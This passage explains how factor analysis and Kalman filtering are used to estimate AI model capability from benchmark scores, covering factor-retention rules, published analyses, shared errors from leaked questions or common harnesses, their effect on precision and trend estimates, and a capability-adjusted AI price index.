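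Maimon and colleagues used the same kind of score for several factors and call it a Thomson score, after the Godfrey Thomson of the dice experiment. The interval above also treats the loadings as exact. When the loadings are estimated from a few dozen AI models, they are uncertain too, so the true interval is wider.

### Rules for keeping factors

A second factor always improves the fit to the data at hand, even if it only captures chance patterns, so the evaluator needs a rule for when to stop adding factors. The simplest rule is to keep every component whose eigenvalue is above 1. A standardised benchmark has variance 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 explains less variance than a single benchmark. In the running example, this rule correctly keeps one component.

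Keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1 works badly in small samples, because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even if the benchmarks are unrelated. Parallel analysis corrects for this by shuffling the scores within each column, which removes any real correlation between benchmarks, and calculating the eigenvalues again. After thousands of shuffles, the evaluator keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the matching eigenvalue in, for example, 95% of the shuffled tables. Krakauer applied both rules to nine AI models and six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, so the first rule kept two components, but parallel analysis kept only one because its threshold for the second eigenvalue was 1.92.

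Parallel analysis can also keep too few factors. The 12 tests of Ilić and Gignac had an average correlation of 0.73, so the first eigenvalue was at least 9.0 and the other eleven summed to at most 3.0. The threshold for keeping a second factor was above 1, which is more than a third of that remainder. Parallel analysis kept one factor, but the one-factor model fitted poorly, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.81. Ilić and Gignac also cite a finding that parallel analysis picks the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

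Another approach is to compare factor models with different numbers of factors by how well they fit, with a penalty for complexity. The Hull method, for example, selects the point after which extra factors improve the fit only a little. An evaluator can also hide some scores, fit the model to the rest and keep the number of factors that best predicts the hidden scores. Kearns describes a similar use of prediction by Ruan and colleagues, with 77 AI models and seven benchmarks. The first component explained about 80% of the variance, but three components best predicted performance on other tasks.

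These rules disagree because they test different things. Parallel analysis tests whether a component is larger than chance would produce, fit measures check whether the model reproduces the correlations, and prediction tests whether an extra factor is useful for new scores. A small but real factor can fail parallel analysis and pass the other two. Prediction seems the most relevant criterion for forecasting scores, but a factor that improves prediction isn't necessarily an ability. For example, if leaked pages raised some models' scores on both A and B, a second factor representing the leak would help predict B from A.

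### From one factor to eight

Published analyses of AI models have kept between one and eight factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, and Ilić and Gignac soon afterwards found one dominant general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found one factor, in data collected by Artificial Analysis. Their paper introduces a benchmark called NeuroCognition, but the factor analysis covers ten standard benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and Krakauer's paper use principal components.

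| Analysis | Data | Method and rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Maximum likelihood; Hull method | Three correlated factors, 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Maximum likelihood; parallel analysis, then fit | General factor with 66% of variance, one smaller factor, three error correlations |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Principal axis factoring; eigenvalues above 1 and 85% of variance | Eight factors |
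| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Principal axis factoring; parallel analysis | One factor, 75% of variance |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores on benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal components; parallel analysis | One component with about half the variance, a second of borderline significance |
| Krakauer | 22 models, 4 benchmarks | Principal components; parallel analysis | One component, 93% of variance |

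### The mix of benchmarks

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues included several tasks that measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and these formed a separate factor alongside comprehension and reasoning. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to score lower on the text-prediction factor (correlation −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). A table of scores without text-prediction tasks can't produce the text-prediction factor, and benchmarks for recent AI models rarely include such tasks.

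The three factors also rest on little data. The analysis used 351 correlations calculated from 29 models, and a typical correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.77. The Tucker–Lewis index was only 0.61. One small model, InstructGPT-text-ada-001, has a score of −4.0 on the text-prediction factor and accounts for more than half of that factor's variance across the 29 models. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and found three factors similar to the original ones. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of method, but both analyses used the same 29 models, including InstructGPT-text-ada-001.

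Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample but a narrow set of tests. Nine of their 12 tests come from MMLU, so they share its four-option format and probably much of its exposure to training data. This could raise their correlations above what a general ability would produce. Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed ten more varied benchmarks, and all had loadings above 0.76. But when the same researchers gave ten AI models visual reasoning puzzles, the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but including several tests of this kind might well produce a second factor.

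Epoch AI's table was broad enough to suggest a second component. It has positive weights on tests of computer use and other agentic tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and difficult mathematics. The five AI models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness" and connects it with Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. That explanation is plausible, though the component is barely larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from the five most similar AI models, which probably makes the table look more orderly than a complete set of real scores would.

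### The mix of AI models

The same benchmarks can also give different results for a different set of AI models. The closer the models are in capability, the more of the differences between their scores come from benchmark-specific errors. Suppose the variance of the factor in the running example falls from 1 to 0.5 while the equations and error variances stay the same. The correlation between A and B then falls from 0.72 to 0.57, and the first component's share of the variance falls from 67% to 55%.

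Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with sparse data over many years tend to correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. For 19 models on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance in the raw scores, but only 77% after he removed each benchmark's linear trend over time.

Krakauer also grouped the models by release date. On the four benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, the first component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those released in the next six months, and 64% for those released from September 2024 onward. He argues that developers had begun to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length before answering.

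The three periods contain 8, 7 and 4 models, far too few to establish such a decline. In Krakauer's shuffled tables of seven models, the first component reached 64% of the variance about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with four models. The second eigenvalue for the last period is above 1, but this is weak evidence of a second factor because four models leave at most three non-zero eigenvalues, which must average at least 1.33. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor.

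His stronger evidence is that the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two of these periods, on five benchmarks with seven models in each period. Krakauer points out that models released within a few months of one another have little time trend to inflate their correlations. But average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, so the later models' scores may have been closer together and nearer the benchmarks' upper limits. Either change could lower the first component's share without any specialisation.

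Kearns doubts that AI models form a population in the usual statistical sense. Developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the range of available models changes quickly. A factor's share of the variance is therefore best read as a property of the models and benchmarks studied, rather than a constant for AI models in general.

### Rules and rotation

Maimon and colleagues found eight factors partly because they kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. That threshold is very lenient, since with 60 models and 44 unrelated tasks, chance alone would give a largest eigenvalue of a little over 3. Some of the eight factors are also weak. The highest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so it explains at most 14% of the variance in any task.

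Maimon and colleagues tested the stability of their eight factors by removing 30% of the models at random. All eight reappeared with similar loadings, which suggests that they do not depend on a few unusual models. Using six or seven factors merged distinct groups of tasks, while using nine or ten produced redundant factors. The researchers describe eight as a practical balance and do not claim that it is the one correct number.

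Rotation makes multi-factor results look more different from one-factor results than they are. Maimon and colleagues assume that the factors are uncorrelated, so a general ability that affects every task has to appear in several factors. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate, and the correlations were 0.22, 0.43 and 0.51. Positive correlations like these are compatible with a general factor that influences all three. An analysis that finds several factors can therefore be consistent with one that finds a single dominant component.

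### Shared errors behind a dominant factor

A large first factor does not show that the benchmarks measure one thing or that their errors are independent. In the running example, when A and B share an error with covariance 0.10, the first component's share of the variance rises from 67% to 69%. It would reach 71% if their errors were perfectly correlated. The second eigenvalue stays at about 0.6 in both cases. An evaluator who looked only at the eigenvalues would mistake the shared error for slightly stronger evidence of a single capability.

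In Ilić and Gignac's accepted model, a general factor accounts for 66% of the variance, but the model also needs a smaller factor for knowledge and reading tests and three correlations between errors. One correlation links the European and US history tests, whose scores correlate at 0.97. Another links the common-sense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and the third links two sets of school mathematics questions. Ilić and Gignac added the third because the fitted model indicated that it would improve the fit, so it needs confirmation in other data.

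Extra factors can be equally ambiguous. Maimon and colleagues used a single AI model, DeepSeek-R1, to grade all 19 tasks that required written answers. A factor made up largely of such tasks could reflect the grader's biases as well as an ability, and it would still appear no matter how many of the tested models the evaluator removed.

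## What goes wrong when shared errors are treated as independent

Scores from benchmarks that share leaked questions, a harness or a grader correlate more strongly than capability alone would make them. A fit that assumes independent errors attributes all of that correlation to the factor. The resulting estimate gives too much weight to the benchmarks that share the error, and its reported uncertainty is too small. The size of both problems can be calculated exactly in the running example.

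### Fitting A, B and C as if their errors were independent

The true loadings of A, B and C are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The shared error, with its covariance of 0.10, raises the correlation between A and B from 0.72 to 0.82 but leaves their correlations with C at 0.63 and 0.56. An evaluator who assumes independence gets the squared loadings from the three-benchmark formula:

loading_A² = 0.82 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.9225

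loading_B² = 0.82 × 0.56 / 0.63 = 0.729

loading_C² = 0.63 × 0.56 / 0.82 = 0.430

The fitted loadings are 0.960, 0.854 and 0.656. The loadings for A and B are too high because their product now has to equal 0.82. C's is too low because its products with the other two still have to equal 0.63 and 0.56. The fitted factor therefore mixes capability with the shared error. You can't detect this from the fit, because the loadings reproduce all three correlations exactly.

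The loadings are only slightly wrong, but the weights are further off because A's fitted error variance is about 0.078, less than half the true 0.19.

| Benchmark | True error variance | Fitted error variance | Best weight | Weight from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.078 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.271 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.570 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The best weights depend on the error covariance. B gets less weight than C despite its higher loading, because B's score contains some of the same error as A's. The fit that assumes independent errors gives C only a third of its best weight.

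### Poorer weights and false precision

The formula for the factor score also gives the score's uncertainty under the fitted model. The squared loading divided by the error variance is 11.90 for A, 2.69 for B and 0.76 for C. Adding these to the 1 from the starting distribution gives 16.35, so the implied error variance of the factor score is 1/16.35, or 0.061.

The actual mean squared error is the average squared difference between the factor score and true capability:

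variance of the factor score − 2 × its covariance with capability + 1

With the weights from the fit, the factor score has a variance of 0.9388 and a covariance of 0.8857 with capability, which has a variance of 1. The mean squared error is therefore 0.9388 − 2 × 0.8857 + 1, or about 0.167.

To find the best attainable error, we have to treat A and B as a pair. Together they contribute

(0.81 × 0.36 − 2 × 0.72 × 0.10 + 0.64 × 0.19) / (0.19 × 0.36 − 0.10²) = 4.61

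units of information, compared with 6.04 if their errors were independent. Adding 0.96 for C and 1 for the starting distribution gives 6.57, so the best attainable error is 1/6.57, or 0.152.

Poorer weights thus raise the mean squared error by 10%, from 0.152 to 0.167. The factor score's correlation with capability falls from 0.921 to 0.914, so the ranking of AI models is only slightly less accurate. Overconfidence is the more serious problem. The actual mean squared error is 2.7 times what the independence assumption implies, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true capability of only about 76% of AI models.

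The AI model from the previous section scores 1.5 on A, 0.5 on B and 1.0 on C. The fit that assumes independent errors gives it a factor score of 1.30, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.8. The best weights give 1.24, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.0. The two estimates are close, but the second interval, which accounts for the shared errors, is more than 50% wider.

Knowing the error covariance corrects the interval but doesn't remove the error from any particular score. Suppose two AI models are equally capable, but one trained on the leaked pages and gained 0.63 on both A and B. On average, the fit that assumes independence puts that model 0.60 ahead. The best weights still put it 0.50 ahead, because the covariance doesn't show which models trained on the pages.

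If the shared cause moves the two errors in opposite directions, the fit is underconfident instead. With an error covariance of −0.10, A and B correlate at only 0.62. The fitted model then implies an error variance of 0.171, while the actual value is 0.110 and the lowest attainable is 0.087.

### How many independent benchmarks a suite is worth

An evaluator might hope to fix the problem by adding benchmarks. Whether that works depends on how the errors of the new benchmarks correlate with the rest. Suppose that *p* benchmarks have equal loadings and equal error variances, and that every pair of errors correlates at *r*. Then they are worth

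*p* / (1 + (*p* − 1) × *r*)

benchmarks with independent errors. This is the formula for related AI models from the list of shared errors, applied to columns instead of rows. With *r* = 0.3, 12 benchmarks are worth 12/4.3, or 2.8 independent ones. As *p* grows, the value approaches 1/*r*, so no number of such benchmarks is worth more than 3.3.

The reported uncertainty still keeps shrinking. If every benchmark has a true loading of 0.7 and the errors correlate at 0.3, every correlation between scores is 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.51, or 0.643. A one-factor model with independent errors fits these correlations perfectly, with loadings of 0.80.

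| Benchmarks | Worth in independent benchmarks | Implied error variance | Actual mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.156 | 0.371 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 0.044 | 0.287 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.006 | 0.258 |

The actual error is a little over twice the error implied by assuming independence when there are three benchmarks, and more than 40 times as large when there are a hundred. Adding benchmarks gives a more precise estimate of the sum of capability and the common error, but it doesn't separate the two.

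The estimates from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard give a rough *r* for real benchmarks run through one harness. A single benchmark's error variance was 0.78, of which 0.13 came from the harness, so *r* is 0.13/0.78, or about 0.17. The nine benchmarks are then equivalent to 3.9 independent ones, and no number of benchmarks run through this harness would be equivalent to more than 6. The harness estimate has a wide interval, though, and this limit would be below 3 at the top of the interval and almost nonexistent at the bottom.

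### When correlated errors average out

Economists who extract factors from large collections of statistics have reached a more optimistic conclusion. In 1983, Chamberlain and Rothschild introduced the approximate factor model, which allows errors to correlate as long as the correlations are weak. *Principal Components and Regularized Estimation of Factor Models* (2017) defines such a model as having *r* factors if, as the number of series (here, benchmarks) grows, the *r* largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix grow without limit while the next one stays bounded. In this definition, *r* is the number of factors, not a correlation.

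A sufficient condition on the errors is easier to check. For each benchmark, the evaluator adds up the absolute covariances of its error with every benchmark's error, including its own. If these totals stay below a fixed limit however many benchmarks there are, the errors meet the requirement. With standardised errors that all correlate at 0.3, the total for 100 benchmarks is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7, and it grows with each added benchmark. If errors correlate at 0.3 only within blocks of four benchmarks, the total is always 1.9. We also divide *p* by this total to get the number of independent benchmarks.

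| Which errors correlate at 0.3 | Worth of 12 benchmarks | Worth of 100 benchmarks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Pairs within each of four equal blocks | 7.5 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| Pairs within blocks of four benchmarks | 6.3 | 52.6 | None |

Adding benchmarks keeps improving the capability estimate only if their errors come from new sources. A twentieth programming test run through the same harness enlarges an existing block of tests with shared errors, while a test with its own questions, harness and grader starts a new block.

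In 2002, Stock and Watson, and separately Bai and Ng, proved that principal components recover the factors in large collections of data if the errors are weakly correlated and the factors have non-trivial loadings. *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings* (2021) relaxes the requirement on loadings. With *p* benchmarks, factor values can be estimated if the sum of the squared loadings grows faster than the cube root of *p*, rather than in proportion to *p*, although convergence is then slower.

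Maximum likelihood has a similar guarantee, even when the fitted model wrongly assumes independent errors. *A Quasi–Maximum Likelihood Approach for Large, Approximate Dynamic Factor Models* (Doz, Giannone and Reichlin, 2012) proves that the method's factor estimates converge to the true factors as the numbers of series and dates both grow. In a table of AI scores without dates, the evaluations are the series, and the AI models take the place of the dates.

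These results require many benchmarks and many AI models. With strong loadings, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of whichever number is smaller. An AI model can qualify for Epoch's index with only four scores, which is too few for its errors to average out much.

In an approximate factor model, the common part of the data and the errors are identified only in the limit of infinitely many series (Barigozzi, 2022, *Principal Component Analysis for High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models in Time Series*). This agrees with the odd-cycle rule, under which no loading is identified if every pair of errors may correlate.

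The guarantee also does not cover the estimate's reported uncertainty. With blocks of four, the estimate converges to the truth, but its variance is about 1.9 times what a model with independent errors implies, however long the suite is. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true capability only about 84% of the time. *Dealing with idiosyncratic cross-correlation when constructing confidence regions for PC factors* (2024) proposes an uncertainty estimate that allows for correlated errors, and conjectures that ignoring the correlation does more harm when the factors are weak.

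### When adding a benchmark makes the estimate worse

Adding a benchmark can make the capability estimate worse when the fit treats correlated errors as independent. This could not happen if the evaluator knew all the error covariances, because the new benchmark could always be given zero weight. With only A, C and D, whose errors are independent, the fit is correct and the mean squared error is 0.147. Adding B and fitting all four benchmarks by maximum likelihood with independent errors raises the mean squared error to 0.157, even with unlimited data and although B has a loading of 0.8. The error variance implied by the fit falls from 0.147 to 0.065, so the evaluator would believe that B had helped a great deal. With the correct covariances, B would have reduced the mean squared error to 0.140.

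Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, studied this problem in economic data. They begin with a researcher who accidentally includes every series twice. This doesn't make the factor estimate more precise, because each copy repeats the original's error. Adding noisier series can even make a plain average less precise. For example, the average of four benchmark scores with independent errors of variance 0.2 has an error variance of 0.05. Adding four more scores with independent errors of variance 1 raises it to 0.075.

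Researchers who assemble economic data usually draw their series from a few broad categories, such as prices and industrial production. They include the most informative series of each category early, so later additions tend to be noisier and are more likely to share errors with series already in the collection. AI benchmarks may well follow the same pattern, since there are many variants of popular mathematics and programming tests.

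Boivin and Ng tested the idea on 147 monthly US economic series. After they fitted the factors, 115 of the series had errors that correlated above 0.5 with those of at least one other series. In the 2003 working-paper version, they used factors from different subsets to forecast economic indicators a year ahead. For four measures of real activity, such as employment and industrial production, factors from all 147 series gave an average forecast error of 0.76, where 1 is the error of a forecast from the indicator's own past. Dropping the series with the most strongly correlated errors left 33, which gave a slightly lower average error of 0.72. For four price measures, the average error was 0.81 with either set.

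However, the improvement from dropping series was fragile. A milder rule that kept 71 series raised the error for real activity to 0.86. The stricter rule gave an error of 0.94 when Boivin and Ng identified the correlated errors with a three-factor model instead of a six-factor one. Keeping all 147 series but giving less weight to those with correlated errors gave 0.72 and 0.74 in the two versions. The results are good evidence that many of the extra series added little, but they don't support a general rule of discarding series with correlated errors.

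Strongly correlated errors can also look like extra factors. *Approximate Factor Models with Strongly Correlated Idiosyncratic Errors* (2019) cites findings that such errors lead researchers to keep too many factors and make forecasts worse.

### Rankings can survive an error that distorts trends

In the running example, the shared error hardly affected the ranking, but it can matter much more for estimates of progress. Suppose true capability rises by 1 unit a year, and leaked questions add 0.5 units a year to the measured capability of newer models. The ranking barely changes, because the newer models were ahead anyway, but measured progress is 50% faster than true progress.

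Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, provides a practical case. The paper constructs a price index for AI services that adjusts for capability. If a new AI model costs the same as an older one but is more capable, the adjusted price has fallen. Zhu fits this equation to prices in overlapping 13-month periods:

log(price) = constant + premium × capability + month effect + error

The month effects track the price of a fixed level of capability. If the premium is 0.5 and posted prices stay constant, capability growth of 1 unit a year means that the adjusted price falls by 0.50 log points a year. Growth of 1.5 units would make the fall 0.75. (A fall of 0.50 log points is about 39%, and one of 0.75 is about 53%.)

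Zhu estimates capability from 4,605 scores for 782 AI models on 64 benchmarks, mostly from Epoch AI's data. Zhu models the logit of each score as a linear function of capability, with a slope and a difficulty for each benchmark, and assumes independent errors of equal variance. GPQA Diamond sets the scale's zero and unit. Ten "anchor" benchmarks, on which both older and newer AI models have scores, link the generations. Zhu fits the anchors first and then holds their slopes and difficulties fixed while estimating everything else, so a fault in an anchor affects the whole scale.

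The reported precision depends on the assumption that errors are independent. The median standard error is 0.084 for the most capable fifth of AI models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth, mainly because evaluators test leading models on more benchmarks. The calculation counts each score as separate evidence, even for the 357 model-benchmark pairs with several published scores. If errors correlate, extra scores add less information than independent scores would, and the leading models' advantage in precision is probably smaller than reported.

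Correlations between the residuals, the parts of the scores that the fit leaves unexplained, could help check the assumption. However, only 9.2% of the residual correlation matrix had enough data to fill in, and no benchmark had a complete row. Even the largest complete block was unusable because its correlations came from different subsets of AI models and together implied an impossible negative variance for some combination of benchmarks. Zhu therefore declined to run a factor analysis and left open whether capability has one dimension or several.

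Zhu also looked for signs of contamination by testing whether AI models with the same estimated capability but different release years scored differently on an anchor. After an adjustment for scores near the ceiling, six of the nine testable anchors showed such differences: MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and the AI2 ARC science questions. Leaked questions could cause this pattern, but so could other differences between older and newer models. Zhu could not make a more direct comparison, between models released before and after each benchmark, for seven of the ten anchors because nearly all the models were released after the benchmark.

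Zhu then removed the six flagged benchmarks and estimated capability again. Across 496 AI models, the old and new rankings correlated at 0.998. Yet in the paper's first version, the adjusted price fell by about 0.24 log points a year instead of 0.73. Changing the zero or unit of the capability scale would not have affected the price index, so the difference came from changes in the relative spacing of the models' scores.

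A revised version of the paper makes the size of this effect much less certain. It ends the index in July 2026 instead of August, because the August prices came from different sources and few listings matched July's. It also compares ways of handling the uncertainty in capability.

| Version and treatment of capability | Yearly fall, all benchmarks | Yearly fall, six removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
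| First version, random draws | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Revised version, random draws | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Revised version, single best estimates | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Zhu had specified in advance the treatment that uses random draws from each AI model's range of plausible capabilities. It gives a difference of 0.17, with a 95% interval that includes zero. A third treatment, which corrects the capability estimates for measurement error, gives a difference of 0.40. Random draws may give the smallest difference because they add noise to capability, which tends to weaken its estimated link with price and so shrink the quality adjustment. The choice of treatment clearly has a large effect on the result.

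The cause of the shift is uncertain too. Removing six of the ten anchors also removes much of the evidence connecting older and newer models, and it may change the mix of knowledge and reasoning that the factor represents. Zhu acknowledges that the test measures how much the index depends on the flagged benchmarks, but it can't confirm that they are contaminated.

Even so, the near-perfect rank correlation did not show that the trend might change. Zhu's comparisons with outside measures have the same limitation. The capability estimates have a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index and 0.70 with people's preferences on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). An error that inflated the scores of each new generation could leave both figures almost unchanged.

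## Tracking capability over time with the Kalman filter and smoother

An error that grows from one generation of AI models to the next can distort the estimated rate of progress while barely changing the models' ranking. To estimate that rate, an evaluator needs to model both how capability changes and how benchmarks measure it. Economists have the same problem with national output. US statisticians estimate its growth each quarter, once from spending and once from income, and the two estimates often disagree. *Improving GDP Measurement* (Aruoba, Diebold and colleagues, 2014) treats both as noisy indicators of one true growth rate.

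The Kalman filter recursively estimates the latent factor at each date from the data up to that date. The smoother then works backwards and revises those estimates with the later data.

### What is moving

AI evaluators have to decide whose capability a time series describes before they can say how that capability changes, because they rarely measure the same thing twice. Unlike an economy, which statisticians measure every quarter, a newly released model usually comes from its own training run and may have a different design from earlier models.

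One option is to track the frontier, meaning the most capable AI model available at each date. Frontier capability stays flat between releases, jumps when a better model appears, and never falls as long as the previous best model remains available.

Another possible series is one developer's successive models. These share staff, data and methods, but they don't form a natural sequence. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in that order, within two months of late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives them 146.4, 140.5 and 149.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Treated as one series, the scores fall by about six points and then rise by about nine, because Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model. It makes more sense to compare each model with the previous one of the same size class. The result also depends on whether unreleased models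 count. The website Globaia reports that METR's figure for Anthropic's progress was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The closest parallel to an economy is a single model during training. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, and can run the same benchmarks on each. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) follows a small language model this way, with checkpoints from step 100 to step 30,800, closely spaced at first and further apart later. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) describes using item response theory to track a model's ability as it trains. The model's capability does develop from one checkpoint to the next, but the series covers only one training run, so it can't measure the progress of the field.

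### Why the highest score so far is too high

Evaluators usually estimate the frontier with a running maximum, the highest score to date. Like the best score across several effort settings, this maximum is biased upwards if the scores contain errors. Later models can't lower it, so a score inflated by error stays in the series until a higher score replaces it.

Suppose developers release one AI model a month, every model has a true capability of 50, and the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The expected maximum score is 50 after one model, 51.1 after two, 52.1 after four and 53.3 after twelve, so it rises by more than three points in a year even though capability is constant. The bias is much smaller if each model is far better than the last, because errors then rarely change which model has the highest score.

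In late 2025, the differences between the top models' scores were small compared with the errors. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, Gemini 3 Flash at 152.9 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, with intervals from roughly 3 points below each estimate to 4 or 5 above. The running maximum uses only Gemini 3 Pro's score.

A constant bias would not affect the estimated growth rate. But the estimate will be too high if the bias grows, for example because more developers are competing near the top, and too low if the bias shrinks as measurement improves. A filter can't remove the bias if it receives only record-breaking scores, because the errors in those scores don't average zero. It is safer to choose models by a rule that ignores their scores, such as including every main numbered release from a few large developers.

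### The state equation

The measurement equation is the one-factor model with a date attached:

score_i,t = intercept_i + loading_i × capability_t + error_i,t

The state equation describes how capability moves from one date to the next:

capability_t = capability_t−1 + drift + shock_t

The drift is the expected growth per period, and the shock is the random departure from it. *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (2024) defines a state-space model as a pair of equations like these, one for the evolution of a latent state and one for the observations. A shock is permanent because the next date starts from the new level, whereas an error, in the simplest version, affects the scores at one date only. Identification is the question of whether real scores contain enough information to separate shocks from errors.

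Aruoba and colleagues' state equation differs slightly because economic growth tends to return to a long-run average. AI capability has no obvious level to return to, so the equation here carries the last value forward in full. If the dates are unevenly spaced, as releases and checkpoints usually are, the evaluator multiplies the drift and the shock variance by the elapsed time. Over three months, a monthly drift of 2 becomes 6, and a monthly shock variance of 1 becomes 3.

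### Predict, compare, update

Suppose two benchmarks have intercepts of 0 and loadings of 1, so each score equals capability plus an error. The filter predicts a capability of 50 from earlier data, with a variance of 4. The new scores are 54 and 56, and their errors are independent, each with a variance of 4.

The average reading is 55, which exceeds the prediction by 5. Averaging two independent errors halves the variance, so the average has an error variance of 2. The Kalman gain is the share of the surprise that the filter adds to its prediction:

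gain = prediction variance / (prediction variance + error variance of the average)

Here the gain is 4 / (4 + 2), or 2/3. The updated estimate is 50 + 2/3 × 5 ≈ 53.33, and its variance is the prediction variance multiplied by one minus the gain, or about 1.33. The gain would be close to 1 if the prediction were very uncertain, so the estimate would follow the readings, and close to 0 if the readings were very noisy.

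This is the same calculation as the factor score for benchmarks A, B and C, except that it starts from the prediction instead of a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. When benchmarks have different loadings or error variances, each gets its own gain. *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) notes that the result is exact Bayesian inference if both equations are linear and all the shocks and errors are normal.

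If the two errors correlate at 0.5, their covariance is 2, and the average has an error variance of (4 + 4 + 2 × 2) / 4 = 3 instead of 2. The gain falls to 4/7, or 0.57, the estimate falls to 52.86, and its variance rises to 1.71. An evaluator who wrongly assumed independence would still report 53.33 with a variance of 1.33, but the true mean squared error of that estimate would be 1.78. As in the static case, ignoring the correlation changes the estimate only a little but badly overstates its precision.

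Errors are correlated when the state is a developer's general level of capability instead of the capability of one model. A release can be better or worse than that level, which moves all its scores together. If this deviation has a variance of 2 and each benchmark adds an independent error with a variance of 2, each score has a total error variance of 4 and the correlation between any two errors is 0.5. Estimates for the same model at different effort settings can also have correlated errors. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* treats each setting as a separate test-taker, which gives four estimates for Claude Fable 5. A filter that treated them as independent measurements of the field's progress would underestimate the variance of its estimate.

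The filter can handle correlated errors if the evaluator supplies their covariance. Aruoba and colleagues had good reason to include one, since the two growth figures share about a quarter of their underlying counts and use the same price adjustment. When their model assumed independent errors, estimated growth in one quarter had a correlation of 0.56 with growth in the next. Allowing the errors to correlate raised this to 0.70. The same correlation was 0.33 in one of the raw figures and 0.47 in the other. The assumption about errors therefore affected both the estimated growth in each quarter and how persistent growth appeared.

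### The second date and the smoother

Suppose the drift is 2, the shock variance is 1, and the errors are again independent. The prediction for the second date is 53.33 + 2 = 55.33. Its variance is 1.33 + 1 = 2.33, because the shock adds uncertainty. The new readings are 58 and 60, which average 59. The gain is 2.33 / 4.33 = 0.54, so the updated estimate is 57.31, with a variance of 1.08.

The readings at the second date were higher than predicted. Part of the reason may be that capability was already higher than 53.33 at the first date. The smoother makes that revision:

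smoothed_1 = filtered_1 + *J* × (smoothed_2 − predicted_2)

where *J* is the variance of the first filtered estimate divided by the variance of the second prediction, 1.33 / 2.33 = 0.57. The second date is the last one, so its smoothed and filtered values are the same. The first estimate becomes 53.33 + 0.57 × (57.31 − 55.33) = 54.46. Its variance becomes 1.33 + 0.57² × (1.08 − 2.33) = 0.92, which is lower because the later readings also carry some information about the first date.

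| | Independent errors, date 1 | Independent errors, date 2 | Errors correlated at 0.5, date 1 | Errors correlated at 0.5, date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (variance) | 50 (4) | 55.33 (2.33) | 50 (4) | 54.86 (2.71) |
| Average reading | 55 | 59 | 55 | 59 |
| Gain | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Filtered estimate (variance) | 53.33 (1.33) | 57.31 (1.08) | 52.86 (1.71) | 56.83 (1.43) |
| Smoothed estimate (variance) | 54.46 (0.92) | 57.31 (1.08) | 54.10 (1.20) | 56.83 (1.43) |

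An evaluator who monitors capability as results arrive can use only the filter. The smoother suits historical work, but it can blur a sudden change. If a new training method had raised capability abruptly between the two dates, the smoother would attribute part of the rise to the first date. The meaning of a smoothed estimate also depends on what the state represents. Scores from 2025 models can improve an estimate of how capable AI models in general were in 2023, but GPT-4's capability did not depend on what came later.

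### Missing benchmarks

The filter does not need a score from every benchmark at every date. When one is missing, the evaluator drops that benchmark's equation and updates with the rest. With only the reading of 54, the first gain would be 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, and the estimate would be 52 with a variance of 2. With no readings, the estimate would stay at the predicted 50 with a variance of 4, and the variance would rise to 5 at the next date. As before, dropping missing scores is safe only if the reason a score is missing is unrelated to its error.

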